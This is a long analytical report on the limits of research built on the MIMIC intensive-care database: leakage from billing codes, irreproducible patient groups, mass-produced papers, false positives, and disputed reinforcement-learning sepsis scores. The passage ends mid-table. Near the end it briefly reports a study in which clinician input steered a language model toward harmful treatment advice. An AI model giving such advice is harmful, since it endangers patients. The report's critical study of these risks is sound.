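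The error affects some of the 37 papers more than others. A code for diabetes usually describes something doctors knew before the patient arrived, so a model that used only such codes might perform nearly as well in practice. Ramadan and colleagues didn't rerun the 37 models without the codes, and nobody knows how far each score would fall. The death-prediction task in the MIMIC-III benchmark avoids the problem because its inputs are 17 physiological variables.

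MIMIC's openness probably helped this error spread. The database attracts many users who have never worked in a hospital, and the diagnosis table is easy to add. The documentation for both versions includes a warning that the codes are assigned after discharge, so researchers who used them in the 37 papers either missed it or ignored it. One of the papers dates from 2017, eight years before Ramadan and colleagues published their count.

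Openness also made the count possible and let the team test the billing codes on the same patients that the other researchers had used. The team published its own analysis code too. External validation might not have exposed the error, because other hospitals also assign billing codes after discharge. The titles of at least three of the 37 papers mention external validation or data from other hospitals. If those data included the same kind of codes, the same error could have inflated the models' scores there.

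Ramadan and colleagues suspect that leakage is at least as common in research on private data, where the documentation is usually worse and outsiders can't check, though they admit they have no findings to support this. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, which used antibiotic orders as an input, is a similar case, but one example can't show how common the problem is.

The obvious remedy is to use only information that was in the record at the moment of prediction, but this is difficult. For example, American hospitals mark which conditions were present on admission, but staff add those marks after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the computer stored each item, and they want every paper to state when each kind of input becomes available. Researchers could also use codes from a patient's earlier admissions, if nobody has revised them since.

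### Patient groups that nobody can rebuild

Studies of the same database can also differ in ways that readers can't see. In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tried to rebuild the patient groups of 28 published studies that used MIMIC to predict death. All three worked at MIT and had helped build the database, so few people were better placed to succeed. They followed each paper's written description without contacting the researchers, to test whether the paper alone was enough.

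It usually wasn't. The 28 studies contained 38 experiments, and in half of them the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. These are some of the larger discrepancies:

| Patients | Number, published | Number, rebuilt | Died, published | Died, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the medical ICU for 17 to 500 hours | 9,683 | 18,396 | 10.7% | 14.7% |
| Acute kidney failure | 1,400 | 4,741 | 30.7% | 23.9% |
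| Adults with more than six notes | 10,202 | 21,969 | Not given | 13.5% |
| Sepsis, no missing data | 2,002 | 2,251 | 21.1% | 39.6% |
| First ICU stay, no limits on resuscitation | 10,066 | 10,696 | 17.0% | 6.4% |

Every row counts deaths in the hospital except the last, which counts deaths within 30 days of leaving intensive care. Johnson and colleagues call their reconstruction of that last group one of their most faithful, and credit the PhD thesis in which the original researcher described the group at length. But the death rates in the original study and the reconstruction differ by a factor of almost three. A reconstruction can therefore have nearly the same number of patients as the original study but include different patients or define death differently.

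Small omissions caused much of the trouble in rebuilding the studies' patient groups. Many papers did not state the minimum length of stay, or whether a patient who returned to intensive care counted twice. "Medical ICU patients" could mean people in the medical unit's beds or people under the care of its doctors, and in MIMIC these are different groups. Several studies of death after discharge reported far lower death rates than the rebuilt groups had, probably because the researchers had excluded everyone who died in the hospital and thought this too obvious to mention.

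Such differences make it hard to tell whether a better score comes from a better model. Johnson and colleagues trained a plain logistic regression on each rebuilt patient group, with a standard set of inputs and no tuning. It did at least as well as the best model in the original paper in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting, a more flexible method, did so in 82%.

Those percentages are not strong evidence against the published models, since the patients were often different. Many of the original researchers had also been trying to summarise a patient's condition and predicted death only as a check. Johnson and colleagues, who are among the makers of MIMIC, also seem to have misread the description of the MIMIC-III benchmark when they rebuilt it, and other users could make similar mistakes. They compared their 45,493 stays with the benchmark's 42,276, but its death task uses only the 21,139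 that lasted at least 48 hours. Their AUROC for that task may therefore be higher than the published one (0.94 against 0.86) because their patients' outcomes were easier to predict.

One of the 28 studies also shows that the choice of time window can leak the outcome even without diagnosis codes. It predicted death in the hospital from data on the entire stay and reported an AUROC of 0.963. The logistic regression reached 0.977 on the rebuilt group. Death is easy to predict from measurements taken right up to it, so a reader who compared the study's score with those of models limited to the first day would badly misjudge both.

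Sharing the code that selects the patients would solve most of this, but only three of the 28 papers did so. MIMIC's data use agreement now requires it, though the requirement may be newer than some of these studies. Open data doesn't seem to have caused the vague descriptions, which are also common in research on private data, but it gave Johnson and colleagues the records they needed to rebuild the groups and measure the damage.

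Sharing code can also spread errors. A mistake in the MIMIC-III benchmark's code would have affected all 19 of the later papers that Bellamy and colleagues compared, and their results would still have agreed with one another. But the code was public, so anyone could have checked it, and fixing the mistake once would have fixed it for everyone who used the code afterwards.

### Signs of mass production

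Some papers on open data may exist mainly because someone needed a publication. A *paper mill* is a business that produces manuscripts in bulk and sells them to people who want to be listed as authors. With free health data, a mill can produce papers without inventing results or copying images. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of paper mills in papers based on 36 health data sources, including MIMIC.

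They counted the papers that named each source in the title or abstract, then forecast how many there would have been if earlier trends had continued. The forecast came from ARIMA, a standard method for data that change over time, which they fitted to the years from 2014 to 2022. In the version they used, it predicts the change from one year to the next:

change this year = φ × last year's change + θ × last year's forecast error + a new random error

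φ and θ are estimated from the data. Ignoring the errors, if φ is 0.8 and the number of papers rose by 100 last year, the forecast is a rise of about 80 this year, 64 next year and 51 the year after. Spick and colleagues flagged a source if its 2025 count was above the range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. They then checked whether the titles had become more alike and whether the authors' countries had changed.

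Nine sources met the criterion. Together they produced 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast, even though the forecast included growth from 7,655 papers in 2022 to about 11,400. The ranges are rough because nine years of data is not much for this method.

MIMIC was one of the nine, and its figures are among the milder ones.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC titles with "MIMIC-IV" | 7.9% | 29.1% |
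| MIMIC titles with "retrospective" | 9.4% | 22.8% |
| MIMIC titles with "mortality" | 18.3% | 31.1% |
| Last-named authors of MIMIC papers based in China | 381 | 1,017 |

The number of MIMIC papers grew 2.3-fold over those three years. The median growth for all the sources was 1.2-fold, and the number of genomics papers, which the researchers used as a comparison, grew 1.4-fold. Papers on FAERS, the US government's collection of reports on drug side effects, increased 5.6-fold. The number of last-named authors in China rose 2.7-fold for MIMIC papers, only slightly faster than the number of MIMIC papers overall, but 8.3-fold for FAERS papers.

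The growth in MIMIC papers also has innocent explanations. MIMIC-IV became public in 2020 and has since gained several years of patients, so one would expect more papers to use it and name it in their titles. The count of MIMIC papers also rises if more researchers now name their database in the title or abstract, even if the amount of research stays the same. Kallout and colleagues found in their review that the number of MIMIC papers was already rising well before 2022.

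None of this proves fraud in any particular paper. Spick and colleagues didn't read the papers one by one, and they acknowledge that they can't distinguish a paper mill from many individuals who each use a language model to write faster. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at papers based on NHANES, a US health survey. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* examined 341 papers that each linked a single factor to a disease. Such papers appeared at a rate of four a year until 2021, but 190 came out in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Many used only part of the available data without a clear reason, and the papers made no allowance for chance findings. Nobody seems to have published a similar review of MIMIC papers, but one would probably be worthwhile, since Ho and colleagues found that many of them link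 a simple blood index to death.

Even the worst of these papers may contain nothing false in the usual sense, and the harm comes from how many there are. Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, point out that such papers often use real data and suitable statistics.

### False positives across many papers

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A single test of a relationship that doesn't exist therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. For *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one is:

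1 − 0.95^*k*

At a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% for ten independent tests of relationships that don't exist, and 99.4% for 100. On average, 100 such tests produce five false positives. If 100 teams each run one of the tests and only those with a significant result publish, readers will find about five papers, all wrong, and no sign of the other tests.

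A single team that ran all 100 tests would normally have to correct for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, ask why the rule should change when the tests are spread over several teams. In their example, a researcher runs two tests on a dataset and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. The corrected threshold is 0.025, so only the first result counts as significant. If one researcher runs the first test and another later runs the second, neither makes a correction and both results count, even though the data and the tests are the same.

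They tried three ways for later researchers to correct for earlier tests.

| Method | Threshold for the 1st, 2nd and 10th test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | False positives pile up |
| α-debt: divide 0.05 by the number of tests so far | 0.05, 0.025, 0.005 | False positives still accumulate, but slowly |
| α-spending: use half of the remaining allowance each time | 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00005 | The team that shares its data faces a stricter threshold, and later teams can find almost nothing |
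| α-investing: a significant result adds to the allowance and any other result reduces it | Depends on earlier results | Someone must record every test in order |

With α-debt, the chance of at least one false positive in 100 tests is at most 26%. Thompson and colleagues conclude that no method can simultaneously keep the data open, avoid disadvantaging the original team for sharing, and keep the false positive rate constant.

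They also tried the methods on real brain scans, testing whether the thickness of each of 68 brain regions was related to each of 182 measures of behaviour, 12,376 tests in all. When they corrected for all the tests together, they found two significant relationships. When they treated each measure of behaviour as a separate study, as 182 teams would have done, they found 30 or 44, depending on the correction within each study. With α-debt, they found about three on average. The true number of relationships is unknown, so some of the extra findings could be real, but the researchers think most are false.

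Such corrections are difficult to apply to MIMIC. If each of the 1,150 MIMIC-IV articles Ho and colleagues counted had run a single test, α-debt would have reduced the significance threshold for the last test to about 0.00004. That seems unreasonable, because a study of ventilators has little to do with a study of blood fats. Thompson and colleagues suggest correcting only for tests that a single team would have corrected for if it had run them together, but statisticians have argued for decades about which tests those are. Nobody knows how many tests people have run on MIMIC, since nonsignificant results seldom appear in print. Of the association studies Kallout and colleagues reviewed, 84% reported a significant result.

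Stricter thresholds also don't screen out associations that are real but misleading, which may be the larger problem with tens of thousands of patients. *Serum uric acid variability and short-term mortality in chronic kidney disease* (2026) is an ordinary example, with no sign of misconduct. The researchers found that patients in a Wuhan hospital whose uric acid levels varied more were more likely to die, then repeated the analysis on 5,350 patients in MIMIC-IV. There, each standard deviation of extra variability was associated with a 32% higher rate of death. The estimate is so precise that it would remain statistically significant after a correction for millions of tests, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But uric acid might vary more in the sickest patients, because their kidneys were failing or their treatment was changing quickly, and those patients would also be more likely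 to die. Adjusting for other differences between patients reduced the figure from 48% to 32%. A better adjustment might reduce it further, but it could not account for anything the hospital didn't record.

Predictive models are less exposed to this kind of error, because a misleading association can still predict well. A related problem arises when researchers choose among models by test score.

### What publishers have done

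Several publishers no longer rely on reviewers alone to sort good papers from bad ones. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025), Frontiers has required independent external validation of all studies of health datasets since May 2025. One of its journals had rejected 739 papers on FAERS since July 2024 and published nine after updating its guidelines in 2025. Another publisher's journal, *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety*, published 174 FAERS papers in 2024, nearly 60% of its output. In July 2025 it stopped accepting uninvited ones.

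PLOS, a non-profit publisher, automatically rejects studies of existing health databases unless the researchers also validate the results, for example with an experiment. Its editors explain this policy in *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* (Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025), and advise researchers to choose the question before the dataset, register the analysis plan in advance and repeat the analysis on other data. PLOS has said it also considers the age of the dataset, which could count against MIMIC-III, whose last patients arrived in 2012.

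*Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a milder approach. Researchers must list their own recent papers on open datasets and any earlier studies of the same question in the same data. They must also explain what is original, how they corrected for multiple tests and how they used AI. This would help with the problem that Thompson and colleagues describe, but only for published tests. The editors warn against treating papers from poorer countries as suspect, since open data give researchers there a rare chance to do this work.

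The main objection to automatic rejection is that it also blocks good research. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report that the journal *PLOS One* now rejects 94% of these papers, up from 40%. They consider this rate high and worry about its effect on early, exploratory work. They add that inexperienced researchers may write weak papers without bad intent. FAERS has also led to useful research. An analysis of its reports suggested that pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, might raise the risk of bladder cancer, and later studies supported the finding and led to a change in the drug's label. But a less careful FAERS paper linked sildenafil to pulmonary hypertension, a condition that doctors prescribe it to treat.

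A demand for extra data also favours researchers backed by a hospital or laboratory. In *AI-Enabled Exploitation of Open Science* (2026), a reply to a critic, Spick and colleagues accept that blanket restrictions would harm researchers with few resources. They still want stricter publishers and controlled access to data, because they think AI is outpacing gentler measures. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* supports them on one point: AI can write the declarations required by a checklist as easily as it writes the paper. Rumi Chunara, who depends on public data and helped test how models transfer between eICU hospitals, calls the new policies reasonable, according to NYU Tandon's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*.

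If required to use a second dataset, many intensive care teams would probably repeat the analysis on MIMIC, as the uric acid researchers did. That is better than no check, but it would do little to catch an error that both datasets share, such as using codes assigned after discharge or a marker that only reflects how ill the patient is.

Corrections after publication are unlikely to fill the gap. Retraction Watch found only two retractions of FAERS papers, one of them because a co-author had not agreed to be named. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist who studies these papers, told the site that they are hard to retract for fraud "because there is no fraud".

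Spick and colleagues prefer controlled access as a remedy, but MIMIC is on their list even though PhysioNet already has to approve its users. PhysioNet doesn't assess what those users plan to study. Spick and colleagues also want researchers to register their analyses in advance. If PhysioNet published those plans, later teams could count earlier tests, including the failed ones, and a reviewer could check whether the plan for a model included diagnosis codes. Someone would have to run the register, though, and PhysioNet has few staff to spare.

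## Can one database show that clinical AI is safe?

A MIMIC study can be reproducible and free of leaked outcomes and chance findings without showing that its model is safe to use. People who call a clinical model safe may mean that it predicts well, that patients do better when staff act on its output, or that it does no unacceptable harm. Records from one hospital can be good evidence of how well a model predicts at that hospital. They are much weaker evidence of benefit, because staff treated those patients without the model. Records can also show that a model is dangerous, but they can't show that it is harmless.

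A model that predicts treatment accurately does not necessarily give good advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes an early study led by Celi that used the MIMIC-II records of 3,014 patients to predict how much fluid each would need on the second day of intensive care. The best model was right 77.8% of the time. But the records show only how much fluid patients received, and nobody knows how much they needed, so even a model that predicted doctors' choices perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

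### The AI Clinician

Doctors usually treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. If blood pressure stays too low, they add *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients who reach this stage, called septic shock, die in the hospital. Doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors.

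In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented a system that recommends doses of both. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program looks for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward. Such programs normally learn by trial and error. Since nobody would let one experiment on patients, it learned from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III:

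1. The team divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks. Using 48 variables, such as age and blood pressure, they sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, called states.
2. They divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible treatments.
3. In four-fifths of the admissions, they counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each treatment. They ignored any move seen fewer than five times, so that the system would recommend only treatments that doctors had used fairly often.
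4. A patient who survived for 90 days earned the program 100 points, and a death cost it 100. The program then calculated which treatment in each state led to the most points in the long run.

The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. The team tested it on 79,073 admissions from the eICU Research Institute database, a much larger, private counterpart to the free eICU database. The recommendations scored a median of 84.5 points, against 56.9 for the doctors' own treatment. The death rate was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

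An average of 84.5 is possible only if fewer than 8% of patients die, less than half the actual hospital death rate of 16.4% in that database. That would be an extraordinary improvement, since Komorowski and colleagues themselves wrote that all attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed.

### Judging a treatment that patients did not receive

The score of 84.5 comes from *off-policy evaluation*, which uses the records of patients whose doctors followed one set of treatment rules (a *policy*) to estimate how patients would have fared under another.

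Suppose a hospital has 80 moderately ill patients and 20 severely ill ones. Doctors give a drug to a quarter of the first group and three-quarters of the second.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Weight | Number after weighting | Deaths after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill, drug | 20 | 2 | 4 | 80 | 8 |
| Severely ill, drug | 15 | 6 | 1.33 | 20 | 8 |
| Moderately ill, no drug | 60 | 9 | 1.33 | 80 | 12 |
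| Severely ill, no drug | 5 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 12 |

In both groups, the death rate was a third lower with the drug. But overall, 23% of treated patients died, compared with 18% of untreated patients, because doctors mostly gave the drug to the sickest.

Weighting corrects for this. Each patient's weight is 1 divided by the chance that someone in the same condition would get the same treatment. A quarter of the moderately ill patients received the drug, so each one who did counts as four patients. After weighting, the estimate is 16 deaths if all 100 patients get the drug and 24 if none do, compared with the 20 deaths that actually occurred.

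The method fails if the records don't show who was severely ill. Every treated patient then has the same weight, and the drug looks harmful again. The method also fails if doctors never left a severely ill patient untreated. The estimate for withholding the drug would then come only from moderately ill patients, whose death rate of 15% would look better than the 16% for treating everyone.

When doctors make a series of decisions, the weights multiply:

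weight = (p₁ ÷ d₁) × (p₂ ÷ d₂) × (p₃ ÷ d₃) …

Here p is the chance that the new policy would choose what the doctor chose at that step, and d is the chance that doctors in general would choose it. If the policy recommends exactly one treatment at each step, p is 1 when the doctor agreed and 0 otherwise, so a single disagreement removes the patient from the estimate. If doctors agree with the policy 70% of the time, 24% of patients are left after four decisions and 1% after 13.

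Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this loss with a similar system built on 19,275 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test set were usable. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks instead of 13. Even a policy that always recommended the doctors' most common choice left only 167 usable patients. If five of 25 patients die, the true death rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 41%, a range far too wide to show that one treatment is better than another.

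To reduce this problem, Komorowski and colleagues gave the recommended treatment a 99% chance and divided the remaining 1% among the other 24, so no patient's weight fell to zero. But each time a doctor chose a different treatment from the one recommended, the patient's weight was still about 2,400 times smaller than if the doctor had agreed. The few patients whose doctors agreed with the system nearly every time can therefore dominate the result.

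### The dispute over the score

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their model. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that in most of these versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Hardly anyone believes that patients with sepsis do better without fluids or vasopressors, so the high score suggested a fault in the model or the scoring.

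Jeter and colleagues blamed the way the evaluation weights cases. Some patients die despite good care, and those deaths count in full against the doctors. If the system recommends a different treatment from the one the doctors gave such a patient, the death barely counts in the system's score. The system can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about the patients most likely to die.

They also built their own version, using 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, this version recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They also doubted the test on outside data, partly because the analysis included only about 2% of the admissions in the private database. In MIMIC-III, patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended had nearly double the death rate, but in the private database the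 same shortfall made no difference.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, answered the criticisms point by point. Their reply is convincing about the rebuilt version, which used different patients, time blocks and code. One patient's chart proves little. They also showed that their system did not simply withhold drugs, since it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did. That advice may be sound. They cite a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressors helped control septic shock, though this is a weaker result than better survival.

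The reply is less convincing about the scoring. Komorowski and colleagues explain that giving no drugs scored well because the estimate kept only the healthiest patients. This also confirms that a policy can score well because of which patients remain in the calculation. They add that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. But a treatment that 5% of patients receive is still rare, and a patient would have had to receive the recommended treatment many times in a row to carry much weight in the estimate.

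The researchers also used their model to simulate patients under the doctors' treatment, and it predicted a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the actual 22.5%. This shows that the model can reproduce what happened, but it doesn't test its predictions for treatments that doctors seldom gave, on which the claim of better survival depends.

Nobody in this exchange proposed using the system on patients. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" for that and needed testing in clinical trials. Imperial BRC (2018), the research centre that helped fund the work, was bolder in its publicity, reporting that the system had matched or beaten the doctor's decision 98% of the time. Patient records can't establish that a different decision would have been better, because they don't show what would have happened to the patient under it.

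A few months before the AI Clinician appeared in print, Gottesman and colleagues found further weaknesses in this kind of evidence, including in the comparison of death rates by dose. When they plotted death rates against the gap between the actual and the recommended dose, deaths were lowest where the two matched, as in the AI Clinician study. But they got almost the same curve from a policy that chose doses at random and from one that gave no drugs. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so most policies that recommend small doses will produce such a curve.

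The recommendations were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the patients into 100 states, trained the system, then repeated the process with a different random starting point for the sorting. The new recommendations agreed with the old ones only 26% of the time, although the data and the method were the same. The system also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of them had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the data contained almost no failures of minimal treatment. A good average score could hide this mistake, which a doctor would spot at once.

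Three of the AI Clinician's makers, Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, helped to write that critique. They also contributed to *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which recommends asking whether the program had all the information that doctors used, how many patients really counted towards the result, and whether the system would behave as intended in future. The guidelines conclude that stored records are more reliable for refining existing treatments than for discovering new ones.

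### Random doses that beat doctors

By March 2019, researchers had reused the same sepsis data in well over a dozen preprints. In *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how much such results depend on the researchers' choices. They ran 17,550 evaluations, comparing ten policies under three definitions of reward and nine performance measures, for all the test patients and for 12 subgroups.

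The table shows one set of results, with a reward based on a standard hospital warning score and whether the patient died. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | −4.39 |
| No drugs | −4.58 |
| A network trained to copy doctors | −4.22 |
| Random doses | −3.84 |
| DQN, a reinforcement learning method | −3.79 |

By this estimate, patients would have done better on random doses than under their doctors, and the best learning method was barely better than random dosing. By another standard estimate, giving everyone the maximum dose of both drugs ranked second out of ten. Researchers who reported only the results for DQN and the doctors would seem to have found a better treatment for sepsis.

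The best policy also changed with the definition of reward. DQN won most often under one definition and a more cautious method under another. Under a third, the network that copied doctors won more often than any reinforcement learning method. Luo and colleagues still see promise in reinforcement learning because some learned policies did better than the copying network in particular subgroups. But with so many combinations of policy, measure and subgroup, some good results are likely by chance.

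These experiments used one dataset and didn't include the AI Clinician, but they are still strong evidence against the scoring methods, because a method that ranks random doses above doctors' choices can't be trusted to identify a safe treatment. A larger version of MIMIC would help with the shortage of matching patients, but it would still lack doctors' unrecorded reasons for their decisions.

### From stored records to the bedside

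Some of the AI Clinician's developers have since studied its safety directly. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards in the treatment of sepsis and checked how often the system's advice would create them. On MIMIC-III patients, it recommended fewer hazardous treatments than doctors had given for three of the four hazards, with no clear difference for the fourth. The team then changed the reward to penalise hazardous advice and trained a safer version.

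Checking a system's advice for predefined hazards is a better use of stored records than estimating survival, because nobody has to guess what would have happened to the patient if clinicians had followed the advice. For example, a researcher needs only the patient's condition and the system's advice to see that stopping a vasopressor abruptly would be dangerous. But the check covers only the hazards that someone thought to define, in the patients of one hospital.

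The next step was to run the system on current patients. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registration, describes two British studies. In XP1, off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed batches of recent patient data together with the system's advice, which couldn't affect anyone's care. Decentrialz's copy of the XP1 registration, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, lists the study's status as unknown. In XP2, the system was to run in real time at the bedside in four London intensive care units. The registration gives no results. Such a study can show whether the software works and whether doctors use it, but it can't show whether more patients survive unless the researchers compare patients treated with and without the advice.

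Doctors' reactions matter because the score of 84.5 depends on their following nearly every recommendation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, researchers asked intensive care doctors to prescribe for patients from MIMIC-III, in some cases after seeing the AI Clinician's suggested doses. The suggestions clearly changed what they prescribed. Adding a simple explanation made no further difference.

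Doctors may not be able to filter out bad advice, either. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to a system based on the AI Clinician, points out that a treatment's effect on an individual patient is largely unknowable because sepsis is so complex. It also repeats an estimate that such systems could reduce mortality from about 13% to about 5%, though only a trial could confirm this.

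*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) separates the quality of AI advice from its effect on doctors. Experts rated each combination of fluid and vasopressor doses for a set of cases. The researchers compared how often critical care physicians chose the best combination with how often they would have done so by always following the AI. They also counted choices close to the AI's suggestion, since advice can move a doctor part of the way towards it. Such experiments can reveal effects of advice that no stored record contains, but they don't measure patient outcomes.

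### Language models trained and tested on MIMIC

Much of the early work on clinical language models relied on MIMIC even more heavily. In *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models for electronic health records*, Wornow and colleagues (2023) reviewed 84 models built on medical records and found that nearly all the language models trained on clinical notes had used the roughly two million notes in MIMIC-III. They also objected that the usual tests, such as picking out drug names in a note, reveal little about whether a model would be useful to a hospital.

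Hager and colleagues (2024) tested language models under more realistic conditions in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*. They used records from 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients with one of four common abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. Each model started with the patient's history and had to request examinations and tests before making a diagnosis. The models did clearly worse than doctors and often failed to follow treatment guidelines. Their diagnoses could also change when the same information came in a different order.

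Those scores are out of date. MIMIC's data use agreement kept Hager and colleagues from sending patient records to commercial services, so they tested only models they could run themselves, all based on Llama 2, a 2023 model. Current models are far more capable, so a poor result from 2024 is not evidence that they would fail the same test. A good result on that test today would also not show that they are safe.

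A stored case contains only the results of tests that Boston doctors ordered. If a model orders a scan that nobody performed, the researchers have no result to give it and can't tell whether the scan would have been wasteful or led to an earlier diagnosis. A model that orders the same tests as the Boston doctors therefore has an advantage. The missing patients in the sepsis studies caused the same problem, which gets worse if a more capable model finds good approaches that the doctors didn't try.

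Researchers still test newer AI systems on MIMIC-IV cases, but some recent tests are based on how doctors use the models. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) cites HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test based on real conversations with clinicians. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report that what clinicians tell a model can lead it to harmful advice as well as good advice. Researchers can't detect this effect by giving a model a finished record and asking for the diagnosis. And as the title of the *Position* paper suggests, a good answer in a conversation doesn't show what happened to the patient.

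### Where MIMIC has contributed to safety

Work on MIMIC can lead to proper evidence of benefit. Dascena, whose vital-signs system Yang and colleagues later imitated, used the database to develop a sepsis alarm that was then tested in a randomised trial. In *Effect of a machine learning-based severe sepsis prediction algorithm on patient survival and hospital length of stay*, Shimabukuro and colleagues (2017) report randomly assigning patients in two San Francisco intensive care units to the hospital's existing alarm alone or to that alarm plus Dascena's.

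| | Existing alarm | Existing alarm plus new alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 75 | 67 |
| Died in hospital | 16 (21.3%) | 6 (9.0%) |
| Average hospital stay | 13.0 days | 10.3 days |

This is a better kind of evidence than any available for the AI Clinician, because random assignment makes the two groups similar even in ways that nobody recorded. It is still weak because the trial was so small. The true reduction in the death rate could plausibly be from 1 to 24 percentage points, and with one more death in the second group, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test. Staff also knew which patients had the new alarm once it went off, and Dascena employees were among the researchers.

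The trial recorded no adverse events, but that is only mildly reassuring. If none of *n* patients suffers a certain harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For the 67 patients with the new alarm, this is about 4%. Even so, the trial supports Rogers and colleagues' view that MIMIC is a place to start developing a medical product and that proof of safety comes later.

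Researchers can also use MIMIC to find harm that is already happening. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high in people with darker skin. *Assessment of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Oxygen Supplementation Among Patients in the Intensive Care Unit* (Gottlieb et al., 2022) used MIMIC-IV to examine whether this affects treatment. The study compared the clip's readings with laboratory measurements of blood oxygen in 3,069 patients. At the same true oxygen level, readings were about 0.9 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, and about 0.6 points higher for Asian and Hispanic patients.

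All three groups also received 0.2 to 0.3 litres less extra oxygen per minute than White patients. When the researchers allowed for the error in the readings, race and ethnicity no longer predicted how much oxygen a patient got. This suggests staff were responding to misleading readings, though a study of records can't rule out other causes. The study also included only 207 Black, 112 Hispanic and 83 Asian patients, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

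The result matters for AI because a model that treats the clip's reading as correct will underestimate how ill some patients are. Training it to copy the doctors' oxygen settings would also teach it to undertreat those patients. Researchers could discover this in MIMIC because the hospital's staff had recorded both measurements. One hospital's records were enough to show that the danger exists, but showing that a model is free of it would take evidence from every kind of hospital where the model might be used.

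### Evidence for a safety claim

Few sepsis models have got as far as Dascena's alarm. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 75 studies, published up to April 2026, of models that predict outcomes for patients with sepsis. Of these studies, 69 (92%) used MIMIC data.

| Evidence reported | Studies, out of 75 |
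|---|---|
| AUROC or an equivalent | 64 |
| Calibration | 38 |
| Some assessment of clinical usefulness | 37 |
| External validation | 27 |
| Prospective evaluation, on patients followed from then on | 3 |

The count of three may be slightly too low, because elsewhere the review classifies three studies as prospective and another four as retrospective with prospective validation, which would make seven. Either way, over 90% of the models have been tested only on patients whose outcomes were already in the records. Mazza and colleagues judged 45 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of how the researchers analysed their data.

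The models seem to predict better than the older bedside scores. In 17 direct comparisons, the median gain in AUROC was 0.108, and the largest was 0.203. In one, the older score was slightly better. The comparisons come from only nine studies, but each tested the model and the older score on the same patients, unlike the comparison of medians by Kallout and colleagues.

Even the figure for external validation may be too high. One model for septic patients with liver injury had an AUROC of 0.856 in its original test, then 0.880 on MIMIC-III and 0.697 on eICU. The researchers probably built it on MIMIC-IV. If so, the MIMIC-III test used patients from the same Boston hospital, and possibly some of the same people.

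Each kind of claim about safety needs different evidence:

| Claim | What MIMIC can contribute | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
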